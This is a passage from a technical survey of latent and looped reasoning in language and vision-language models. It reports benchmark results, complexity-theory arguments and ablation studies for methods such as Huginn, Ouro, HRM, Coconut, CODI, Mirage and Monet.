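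The other option is to add different layers, and then looping loses. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models, all with an effective depth of 20 layers. They estimated how many ordinary parameters would give the same prediction loss after the same amount of text:

N_effective = N_once + r^φ × N_looped

Here r is the number of loops, and φ measures how much repeating a layer helps, where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as adding a new layer. The measured φ was 0.46. One design has four layers that run once and four that run four times. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, the four looped layers are worth about 7.6 different layers, and the whole model is worth 11.6 but uses as much compute as 20. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one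 with 1 billion. The disadvantage was about as large in a test with roughly 20 times the highest regular compute budget.

The value of φ depends on the design. It fell to 0.38 when the training signal skipped the early loops, a shortcut that Huginn also uses to save memory. It rose to 0.65 when several parallel copies of the state carried information between loops.

Prediction loss may miss an advantage in reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematics problems, but their models were small. Zhu and colleagues found a large one on an artificial task, in which a model has to evaluate expressions such as "+ × 4 5 6", meaning 4 × 5 + 6, and give the remainder after division by 23. It must answer at once, without writing any steps. The first four models below use the same computation per token:

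| Model | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |

Looping suits this task because the model applies the same few rules repeatedly and has few facts to remember. It is much less clear how often ordinary reasoning works this way.

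### More computation, but no more room for facts

A model stores facts in its parameters, and running the same layers again adds no parameters. Zhu and colleagues measured how much small models could store by training them on invented biographies, each with a birth date, university, employer and other details chosen at random. Random details can't be guessed reliably, so the model's predictions show how many bits it has memorised. Models with one loop and models with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter. A random choice among 365 birthdays takes 8.5 bits, so storing it uses a little over four parameters, however many times the model runs them.

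Huginn shows a similar pattern. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it scored 38.2% without help and 49.2% when the prompt included a relevant fact. OLMo-2, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters and far more training text, rose from 46.2% to 53.4%. The extra fact therefore narrowed the gap between the two models from eight points to about four.

Loops can still improve scores on knowledge tests. Schwethelm and colleagues found that looped layers came closer to matching new layers on these tests than on prediction loss. This is consistent with the biography experiment, because a model may need several steps to find a stored fact and connect it to the question.

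### Beyond the trained number of loops

Running a model for more loops than it used in training rarely helps. Parcae's loss falls quickly at first, then levels off near the average number of loops used in training. Ouro gets worse with extra loops. The version of Ouro-2.6B trained to write long solutions scored 50.3% on AIME 2025 with four loops, 46.0% with six and 24.3% with eight. The difference may be due to training, because Parcae was trained with varying numbers of loops, including some above the average, while most of Ouro's training used a maximum of four.

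How much extra loops harm Ouro also depends on the task. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang studied whether extra loops make Ouro's written reasoning less revealing. On most of their eight tasks, Ouro was about as accurate with six or eight loops as with four. Small errors may matter more in contest problems, which need long solutions.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

The most striking results for looping came from networks that can't write text at all. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, has 27 million parameters. It takes in a whole puzzle grid and outputs a whole solution. Two small modules take turns updating two states:

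z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every several steps

Here x is the puzzle. The fast module, f_L, runs until its state nearly stops changing. The slow module, f_H, then updates its state, which gives the fast module a new input. Wang and colleagues compare this to slow planning and quick calculation in the brain.

An outer loop repeats the whole process. After each round, called a segment, training compares the network's current solution with the correct one and adjusts the parameters. The next segment continues from the same states, but the error signal doesn't pass back into earlier segments, which keeps memory use low. The network also learns to estimate whether it should stop or run another segment.

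HRM trained on about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle and solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudokus. It also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, where a solver must infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, scored 34.5%.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind that benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden puzzles for *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of the results, lists scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as HRM's two modules, and most of the performance came from the outer loop. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reports a similar result for Sudoku, where a single eight-layer module run repeatedly roughly matched HRM.

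Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network for both roles and outperforms HRM with only 7 million parameters. Some of its gains have little to do with looping. Ge and Liao note that replacing attention with a simpler way of mixing the cells raised its Sudoku score from about 75% to 87%, and that larger batches and longer training also helped a great deal.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM reaches most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. Voting among 1,000 attempts at altered versions of each puzzle raised accuracy by 10.75 percentage points. TRM also receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and replacing it with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. So on these puzzles, the outer loop probably helps more by giving the network repeated corrections in training than by allowing more computation afterwards.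 Later loops seem more useful in Sudoku, where HRM's intermediate solutions break fewer rules as it goes on. But *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that once HRM reaches a plausible Sudoku solution, further segments add almost nothing.

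## Testing whether hidden steps do the reasoning

Benchmark scores alone can't show whether hidden steps do any reasoning, since much of the success of Coconut and the puzzle network HRM may come from how they were trained. Proofs can establish what a network could compute with hidden steps, and experiments can remove or change those steps to test whether a trained network depends on them. So far, the proofs are much more favourable to the idea of hidden reasoning than the experiments are.

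### Why one pass is not always enough

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives the "word problem" as a standard example. In one version, five cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up after a list of instructions that each rearrange them. Following the instructions in order takes one step per instruction. A faster method merges neighbouring pairs of instructions into single rearrangements, all at the same time, and repeats this until only one rearrangement is left. Eight instructions become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds, and a thousand instructions take ten.

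Complexity theorists study such problems with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and so the number of steps that must happen in sequence. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) defines the class TC⁰ as the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using NOT, AND, OR and threshold gates. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on. TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting. The cup problem is in a larger class, NC¹, where the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

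A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass through them stays within TC⁰ if the precision of the model's numbers grows only logarithmically with the input, as *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) explains. The cup problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, so if such a transformer could solve it at every length in one pass, the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. The limit also applies only as inputs grow, so a 12-layer model might track the cups through 20 instructions and fail at 2,000.

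### What writing, looping and vectors add

A model that writes can record the arrangement after each instruction. Each new step then needs only the last arrangement and the next instruction, so the number of written steps grows in proportion to the number of instructions. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in the input's length, written reasoning can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on length, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the proofs use the written tokens to track the machine's state and tape contents.

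A looped transformer can use the faster method of merging instructions in pairs, so the number of loops only has to grow logarithmically. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that loops can reproduce any deterministic written computation in the same number of iterations. Written steps have the advantage of being randomly sampled. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* cites a result by Xu and Sato that, under certain assumptions, this randomness helps with approximate counting and sampling.

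Continuous thoughts follow one another like written steps, so they also add sequential depth. A later section measures this depth as "opaque serial depth", the amount of computation between steps that people can read. Continuous thoughts are claimed to differ from written steps because one vector can hold several possibilities at once, which is called superposition.

### Searching a graph with one vector

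Suppose a set of one-way roads runs from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, E to F and G to F. Can a driver starting at A reach F or G? If a written chain of reasoning starts with B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back to A and try C.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts can follow both branches together. After c thoughts, its vector is

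t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c

V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, |V_c| is the number of nodes in it, and u_v is the embedding of node v. If every node has its own coordinate, the search goes as follows:

| Thought | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each | Weight of F | Weight of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
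| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

The first layer copies the start and end of each road onto a single position. In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the start of every road. Where they match, it adds the road's end to the thought. A feed-forward block then removes faint traces of other nodes and makes the remaining weights equal. The model answers by comparing the weights of F and G.

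The number of thoughts needed is at most the graph's diameter, which is the length of the shortest route between the two nodes that are farthest apart. When a transformer of fixed depth reasons in writing, the number of steps required by the best known method grows with the square of the number of nodes. A typical ProsQA graph has 23 nodes, and 23 squared is 529, while the solutions take three to six steps.

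This comparison is between a proven method for the vector and the best known method for written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many steps. A written chain can also follow several branches at once by listing "B, C" and then "D, E", though this takes more tokens. The vector must be wide enough to keep the nodes distinct, and it records which nodes the driver can reach but not the route. Reachability suits superposition particularly well because the results from different branches add up to one set.

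### Small models can learn the search

To test whether models learn this method through training, Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA with solutions of three or four steps. Guessing would solve 50% of the problems, and the two-layer model that used continuous thoughts solved nearly all of them. A two-layer model that used written reasoning solved about 75%, and a 12-layer model that used written reasoning solved 83%.

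The trained model partly resembles the construction in the proof. While producing its first thought, it gave links from reachable nodes an average attention score of 2.12 and other links 0.04. By the fourth thought, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, but links on the correct path scored 2.23. The proof weights all reachable nodes equally, whereas the trained model increasingly favours the path to the answer. Training towards a random node at the right distance, instead of the next node in the solution, also gave nearly perfect accuracy.

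Does the same thing happen in a model that already knows language? Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the thoughts from both kinds of model and measured ProsQA accuracy:

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
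| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The models trained from scratch clearly depend on their thoughts, though how far their scores fall without them varies between runs. Three further runs of the two-layer design averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. Scores below 50% presumably mean that the model often outputs a node that isn't one of the two options.

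When hidden states are projected onto the vocabulary, the final answer ranks first from the start in fine-tuned Coconut models, whereas in a model that writes out its reasoning, the next node ranks first until the last step. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models find the answer while reading the question and then copy it from thought to thought.

They suspect that pretraining on text teaches a model to commit to one token. But the models trained from scratch also had a different curriculum, in which a model with i thoughts had to predict the i-th node on the path. The difference may therefore come partly from the curriculum and not only from the lack of pretraining.

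The width of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, one with two layers and vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0%. The other, with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers, scored 72.4%, barely better than its 70.0% without thoughts. The puzzle has only 40 symbols, so 320 numbers should leave room for them all, but training seems to need wider vectors than the proof does.

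Soft tokens, the averages of word embeddings described earlier, show even less superposition when the model hasn't been trained to use them. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, replacing a soft token with its single most likely word left the hidden states almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Most of these soft tokens were already close to one word. The others often blended alternative prepositions or punctuation marks rather than different solutions.

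### Stopping the reasoning early

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested more broadly whether models depend on hidden steps. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with Coconut, which replaces written steps with hidden ones in stages, and with CODI, which trains a model to match a teacher that reasons in writing. The tasks were school arithmetic from GSM8K and logic puzzles from ProsQA and PrOntoQA, which has fewer misleading paths than ProsQA.

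Each model normally used six thoughts. The experimenters inserted the end-of-thought marker after anywhere from none to five, which forced an immediate answer. They then found the point after which more thoughts no longer changed the answer. For written reasoning, they removed whole steps. The table gives the average share of the reasoning that each model needed to reach that point:

| Base model | Task | Written | Coconut | CODI |
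|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GSM8K | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 | ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 | PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic tasks, the latent models nearly always gave the same answer without any thought vectors. This shows that the models don't need the vectors to search for an answer, though they could still search inside their layers while reading the question.

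A second test kept all six positions but replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which removes anything specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic tasks changed by at most 0.2 points. On GSM8K, it fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points, so the arithmetic models rely on what their thoughts contain.

These results also cast doubt on some of Hao and colleagues' evidence of search. In their analysis of ProsQA, the first thought gave one node the highest probability but also gave some to others, and the second gave one node even more. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the highest-probability node is the model's final answer, so the model apparently raises the probability of an answer it has already selected.

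### One model, three ways to answer

Even if the hidden thoughts don't matter on logic puzzles, differences in training could explain why Coconut did so much better than a model trained to answer at once. With GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured 98.0% accuracy on ProsQA for Coconut and 76.0% for immediate answers. Coconut had trained on the written solutions, while the other model had seen only questions and answers. With GPT-2, Coconut also made twice as many passes through the training data.

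To remove this difference, they trained 12 models, one for each combination of task, base model and latent method. Each could answer immediately, write its reasoning or use latent thoughts, depending on a marker after the question. All three modes shared the same parameters and training data. These are the accuracies on two of the tasks:

| Model | ProsQA, at once | ProsQA, latent | GSM8K, at once | GSM8K, latent | GSM8K, written |
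|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| Coconut, Llama | 99.8% | 99.8% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8% | 80.0% | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| CODI, Llama | 96.8% | 96.4% | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

On ProsQA, the 22-point advantage that Coconut gave GPT-2 disappeared. On PrOntoQA, answers given immediately and answers given after latent reasoning scored within 0.3 points of each other. The benefit on these puzzles evidently came from training on solutions, which also improved the answers the models gave without reasoning.

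On arithmetic, written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Latent reasoning clearly beat immediate answers in only one of the four models, CODI with GPT-2, by 5.9 points. This is compatible with the replacement test, which showed that the arithmetic models depend on their latent thoughts. A model can come to depend on these thoughts even if, with different training, it could have done about as well without them.

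The three-mode test may be somewhat unfair to latent reasoning. CODI with Llama scored 56.0% on GSM8K when trained only for latent reasoning and 33.7% when trained on all three modes, a much larger drop than for written reasoning. When trained separately on GPT-2, CODI scored 42.2%, about the same as written reasoning at 41.6%. Cywiński and colleagues, who devised the three-mode test in 2025, got a better result for CODI with Llama, with latent reasoning at 41.6%, written reasoning at 42.1% and immediate answers at 36.7%. The size of the arithmetic gap is therefore uncertain, but neither version of the test shows latent reasoning ahead of written reasoning.

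### Changing the vectors

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, June 2026) added a control trained like Coconut but with learned pause tokens in place of the vectors. Another variant kept Coconut's vectors but mixed in examples from other training stages 30% of the time. All the models started from GPT-2.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with thoughts | GSM8K, without |
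|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut's drop to 7.7% on arithmetic without its thoughts exaggerates how much they contribute. GPT-2 reaches about 17% when trained to answer immediately, so part of the drop must come from testing the model in a situation it never trained for. The mixed-stage model did better without its thoughts, scoring 39.1%, close to the 41.9% for written reasoning. Its training included stages with written steps, so it may have gone back to writing them.

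The pause-token model also showed the supposed signs of a graph search. It gave more probability to nodes leading to the answer and became less uncertain over successive positions, as Coconut did. The mixed-stage model showed the opposite trend even though it fed its vectors back. The pattern therefore can't be evidence that feeding vectors back produces a search.

Aswal and colleagues then used a method called activation patching to find out where the answer comes from. They ran the model on one question, ran it again on a question with a different answer, and copied selected hidden states from the first run into the second. They scored the effect as

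recovery = 1 − (distance after patching / distance before patching)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those in the first run. If patching reduces it from 2 to 0.5, recovery is 75%. On ProsQA, patching the thoughts recovered nothing, while patching the question recovered most of the original behaviour. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together gave the best recovery for CODI and both versions of Coconut, even though the rest of the input came from the wrong question. This is the clearest evidence that these vectors can carry the content of a calculation.

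They also looked for the directions in each thought that most affect the prediction loss. Removing those directions reduced arithmetic accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions did almost nothing. On ProsQA, removing them had no effect, but multiplying them by large factors changed more of Coconut's answers than doing the same to random directions. Aswal and colleagues take this to mean that thoughts vary in how much influence they have and are never simply "used" or "unused". However, the factors went up to 100, which puts the model far outside its normal range, so the scaling result on ProsQA shows that the vectors can affect an answer but not that they normally do.

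Other intervention studies have had mixed results. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) finds that researchers can steer later computation by intervening on early thoughts. But *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that reason with visual vectors and always found at least one uninformative replacement for those vectors that left accuracy roughly unchanged.

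### From possible weights to trained ones

The superposition theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find other weights that reduce the loss. On ProsQA, a pretrained model can reduce the loss by working out the answer as it reads the question. The theorem therefore doesn't show what Coconut or CODI learned. Equally, failures in small fine-tuned models don't show that larger models or better training would fail.

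*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains continuous thoughts using only final answers, on graph reachability and parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). It finds that training concentrates attention on the latest thought, which comes to summarise the earlier ones. It is an open question whether one thought can do this in a mathematical proof, where a model may need to combine several conclusions and revise earlier choices.

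A fair test should train the latent model and the comparison models on the same solutions, for the same number of passes. The comparison models should include one that answers immediately and one that gets as many pause tokens as the latent model has latent thoughts. Experimenters should also replace the latent thoughts with average ones or with thoughts from other questions, rather than only delete them, because deletion changes the format as well as the content.

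The task matters just as much. ProsQA needs at most six steps and GPT-2 has 12 layers, so one pass may well be enough. A better task would have problems of increasing length, like the cups, so that immediate answers eventually fail and any advantage of hidden steps can appear. On one such task, with nested arithmetic expressions, the looped models in the previous section beat an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. Hidden steps can therefore do sequential work that a single pass with equal computation fails to learn, but the studies of Coconut and CODI described here did not test continuous thoughts in a comparable way.

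## Reasoning with images and visual latents

Arithmetic and logic puzzles are usually stated in text, so a model loses little by reasoning about them in text. To reason about a picture in text, a model has to describe it first, and the description may leave out details the model needs.

### How a picture enters the model

Most vision-language models cut a picture into patches. An encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a small network called the projector maps these into the same space as the word embeddings. Nearly all the systems in this section build on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, in which each vector covers 28 × 28 pixels. A 560 × 560 pixel picture therefore becomes 20 × 20 = 400 vectors, which the transformer processes in one sequence with the question.

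The encoder keeps what was useful in its training, so it may lose a faint line or an offset of a few pixels. An ordinary model can take in patch vectors but can't produce them, because its output layer scores only words.

A visual tokenizer removes that restriction through vector quantisation, which lets the model predict a picture one code at a time. The drawback is again rounding, since two patches with slightly different edges can receive the same code. In *Latent Visual Reasoning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) also doubt that a picture keeps its original information after a model decodes and re-encodes it.

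### A jigsaw in words

Suppose a picture is missing its lower right corner, and the model has to choose between two pieces to fill it. A fence rail reaches the gap 40 pixels below the gap's top edge. The rail starts 40 pixels down in one piece and 46 in the other. A written description of either piece would probably be "a rail near the top, sloping slightly". The model could write out measurements instead, but it would need accurate ones for the rail, the horizon and every shadow. A person would put each piece in the gap and see whether the lines meet.

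One way to do this is to give the model tools. The model writes a command to crop, enlarge or paste part of the picture, a program carries it out, and the encoder adds the resulting image to the context. Two such systems, DeepEyes and PixelReasoner, learned to zoom in through reinforcement learning. People can inspect every image the tools return, but the model is limited to the operations its tools provide and has to wait for each result.

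Another way is to have the model draw. Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought (MVoT), which Chengzu Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model to generate a picture of a maze after each move and continue from there. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) retrained it on 1,000 examples. It correctly predicted the outcome of a series of moves 61% of the time but planned only 11% of routes correctly. These results probably understate MVoT's ability. Li and colleagues had used 6,846 examples, and their published result for predicting outcomes was only about two points below that of Yang and colleagues' own method.

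### Visual latents from a helper image

That method, Mirage, skips the drawing. It feeds hidden states back as inputs, as Coconut does, but first trains them to resemble a picture. For the jigsaw, training goes as follows:

1. A program places a candidate piece beside the picture to make a "helper image". For a maze, it draws the correct route in red arrows.
2. A larger model receives the question, the answer and the helper image, and writes a solution that uses the image partway through.
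3. The model being trained turns the helper image into patch vectors, and averaging compresses these into four targets.
4. The model learns to write the text before the image, to output four hidden states that match the targets, and to write the rest of the solution.
5. In a second stage, the targets disappear. The model feeds back its own four vectors, and training adjusts them only through their effect on the text that follows.

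The loss in the first stage is

L = (1 − cos(h, e)) + γ L_text

where h is a hidden state, e is its target and γ is 0.1. On maze planning, the two stages together gave 58% accuracy. Without the first stage it was 52%, and without the second it was 21%, so imitating the picture is not enough.

Li, Sun and colleagues' method, Latent Visual Reasoning (LVR), needs no helper images. Its 438,000 training questions come with a box around the part of the picture that matters. The model learns to reproduce the patch vectors v inside the box:

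L = (1/T) Σ ‖hₜ − vₜ‖² + L_text, up to a weight on the first term

T is the number of patches in the box. After training, the user sets the number of vectors, because the model never learned when to stop. After one attempt to teach it, the model took no latent steps, and after another it often ran to the maximum length, which cut accuracy on one test from 81.7% to 39.8%.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, match the effect of the helper image instead of its features, much as CODI matches the effect of written steps. They first train the model on solutions that contain real helper images. A frozen copy, the teacher, then processes a solution with its helper image. The student generates latent vectors, and a mask lets only those vectors attend to the image. Training compares teacher and student at the words that state what the image shows, such as "the rails meet":

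L = L_text + 2 × Σ over layers of (1 − cos(h_teacher, h_student))

The error signal from the second term passes only through the latent vectors. When Wang and colleagues let it adjust everything else too, accuracy on the same test fell from 82.2% to 46.1%, presumably because the model learned to match the teacher in other ways. In the last stage, the model learns to produce the resulting vectors without a helper image.

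Monet also uses reinforcement learning. The standard method, GRPO, needs the probability of each output, which a vector doesn't have. Wang and colleagues treat an earlier vector as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the model's current vector, so its score is

r = exp(−‖h_old − h_new‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the curve. Training then pulls the model towards vectors that preceded correct answers.

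People can't read these vectors directly, but *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn its own latents back into written steps.

### Latents without a target picture

All three methods require someone to decide what the vectors should resemble. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMVL, a method without this requirement, which learns vectors that make the correct answer likely. It learns two probability distributions over eight latent vectors Z. The prior, p(Z | question), depends on the picture and the question, while the posterior, q(Z | question, answer), also depends on the correct answer.

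During training, the model draws Z from the posterior and learns to write the answer from it. In use there is no answer to look at, so it draws from the prior. The danger is that the posterior takes a shortcut. In the jigsaw, Z could come to mean "the second piece", and a prior that imitates it would learn nothing about matching edges. AMVL therefore trains on

L = L_text + β KL(q ‖ p) + γ KL(p ‖ q)

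where KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The first KL term adjusts only the prior, and the second adjusts only the posterior. Suppose both are bell curves with a variance of 1, the prior centred on 0 and the posterior on 3 because of the answer. Each KL term is then 3²/2 = 4.5. With the first term alone, the prior would move all the way to 3. The second pulls the posterior back towards values that the question alone supports.

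### Results against text-only training

The fairest comparison is with the same base model trained on the same examples but without latents. Where there were several such models, the table uses the best one, except for maze planning, where it lists results with and without written reasoning separately. V-Star contains questions about small details in large photographs, HRBench-8K uses even larger pictures, and MMVP tests subtle visual differences.

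| Method | Test | Base model | Text only, same data | Visual latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage, answer only | Maze planning | 6% | 72% | 76% |
| Mirage, written reasoning | Maze planning | 6% | 47% | 58% |
| Mirage | Jigsaw | 58% | 87% | 88% |
| LVR, 8 vectors | V-Star | 78.5% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| LVR, 8 vectors | MMVP | 66.7% | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| Monet | V-Star | 76.4% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Monet | HRBench-8K | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.0% |

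Visual latents score higher in every row, but mostly by small margins. Monet's lead on V-Star amounts to three of 191 questions. Mirage's 11-point gain on mazes is measured against written reasoning, which did far worse than no reasoning at all. Yang and colleagues suggest that some perceptual tasks don't benefit from explicit reasoning, and that mistakes in the larger model's written solutions may also have hurt performance.

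AMVL scored 84.3% on V-Star, six questions more than the same design trained with only the text loss, which scored 81.2%. On seven tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, it averaged 66.9%, compared with 56.1% for the base model and 57.4% for Monet. Its jigsaw score was 77.3%, up from 45.3%. However, the BLINK comparison includes no text-only model trained on the same data.

Scores also vary between laboratories. Wang and colleagues measured 55.5% for Monet on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of everyday visual questions. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 46.9%, barely above the base model's 45.8%. On V-Star, Monet tied with the tool-using DeepEyes in the first paper, but DeepEyes led by 90.0% to 83.3% in the second. It's therefore unclear whether latents can replace actually zooming in on an image.

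### Replacing the latents

Wang and colleagues found that Monet did worst on the perception tests when they removed its latents, and concluded that the gains come from the vectors. But removing the latents also changes the format Monet was trained on. Li, Chen and colleagues kept the latent positions and put the same vector in all of them, for every question. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V-Star and fell by 1.0 on HRBench-4K and 0.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. They also wrote 30 new questions about the parts of the V-Star pictures that the original questions covered, and gave Monet its latents without the picture. Monet scored 76.7% with the picture, but with only the latents it did worse than models that guessed from the question text alone.

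*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, whose replacement tests were described in the previous section, also gave LVR the correct vectors, computed from the true helper image. On questions like those in LVR's training data, the model scored 73% with its own vectors, 77% with the correct ones and 78% with none. Since even the correct vectors were no better than none, the poor quality of LVR's own vectors can't fully explain why they don't help.

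To find out what produces the gains, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, tested the vectors separately from the two special tokens that mark the start and end of a latent block. They trained their own model, MVH, with vectors meant to cover the whole picture as well as the relevant details, and also tested Monet and a method called ILVR. Changing the vectors moved average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. On the questions that a model answered correctly only with its latent block, most of the MVH and ILVR versions still got 78% to 100% right with the two tokens alone.

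They also copied vectors from the model's run on one question into its run on another. The model switched to the first question's answer only 5% to 13% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. The model's attention to the picture was narrower at the latent positions than while it wrote its answer. The markers may therefore work as a learned signal to look more closely, though the attention finding is only a correlation.

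### Words in place of latents

Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the helper images in Monet's training data with written descriptions. After filtering out flawed examples, they trained a model called CapImagine on the remaining 17,000. It scored 85.9% on V-Star and 70.7% on HRBench-8K. Monet, retrained on the same examples, scored 79.6% and 67.9%. CapImagine answered about as fast as Monet and nearly twice as fast as DeepEyes.

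CapImagine's answers clearly depend on the descriptions. When another model rewrote them to point to a wrong answer, V-Star accuracy fell to 22.5%. This is a harsher test than the one for Monet, because a misleading description adds false information, while a fixed vector only removes information. Even so, the result is some evidence against the claim that words are the bottleneck, at least on tests that mostly reward finding the right detail, where a description such as "The sign says 42" can keep everything needed to answer the question. The jigsaw is a better test of that claim. CapImagine scored 64.7% on it and Monet 50.0%, but the base model already scored 62.7%.

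### Making the content matter

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* traces the problem to the training data. Most helper images are crops of the original picture, so the model can get the same information from the picture itself. With a method called LanteRn, a model given the correct vectors scored 79%, the same as one trained with pause tokens in their place. When the relevant part of each picture was hidden and visible only in the helper image, scores were 75% with the correct vectors and about 60% with uninformative ones.

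A second experiment used shapes like Tetris pieces. The model saw one shape before and after a rotation and had to choose the picture that applied the same rotation to another shape. It scored 86% when given correct vectors from a helper image showing the rotation, and 25% to 30% when given uninformative ones, where guessing gives 25%. When it had to produce the vectors itself, it scored only 33%, about the same as with pause tokens (34%). The vectors it produced were almost identical from one puzzle to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

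Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, change the loss instead. In four models, including Mirage and Monet, they found that damaging the latents usually affected the probability of the answer much less than damaging the written reasoning. Their method, AnchorSim, runs the model twice during training, once normally and once with the latents hidden, and adds the term

L_anchor = −JSD(predictions with latents, predictions without)

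JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical, so this term penalises the model for ignoring its latents. Alone, it could reward arbitrary differences, so a second term pulls the model's text towards that of a slowly updated copy with access to the correct answer.

Changing the first block of latents and letting the model continue from there altered 29% to 37% of AnchorSim's answers, compared with 15% to 17% for a model trained in Mirage's way. It also lowered AnchorSim's accuracy from 60% by up to 9 percentage points, which suggests that the latents contain useful information and don't just make the answers sensitive to changes. *VideoLVR* (2026), which applies visual latents to video, also reports that its model benefits from their content.

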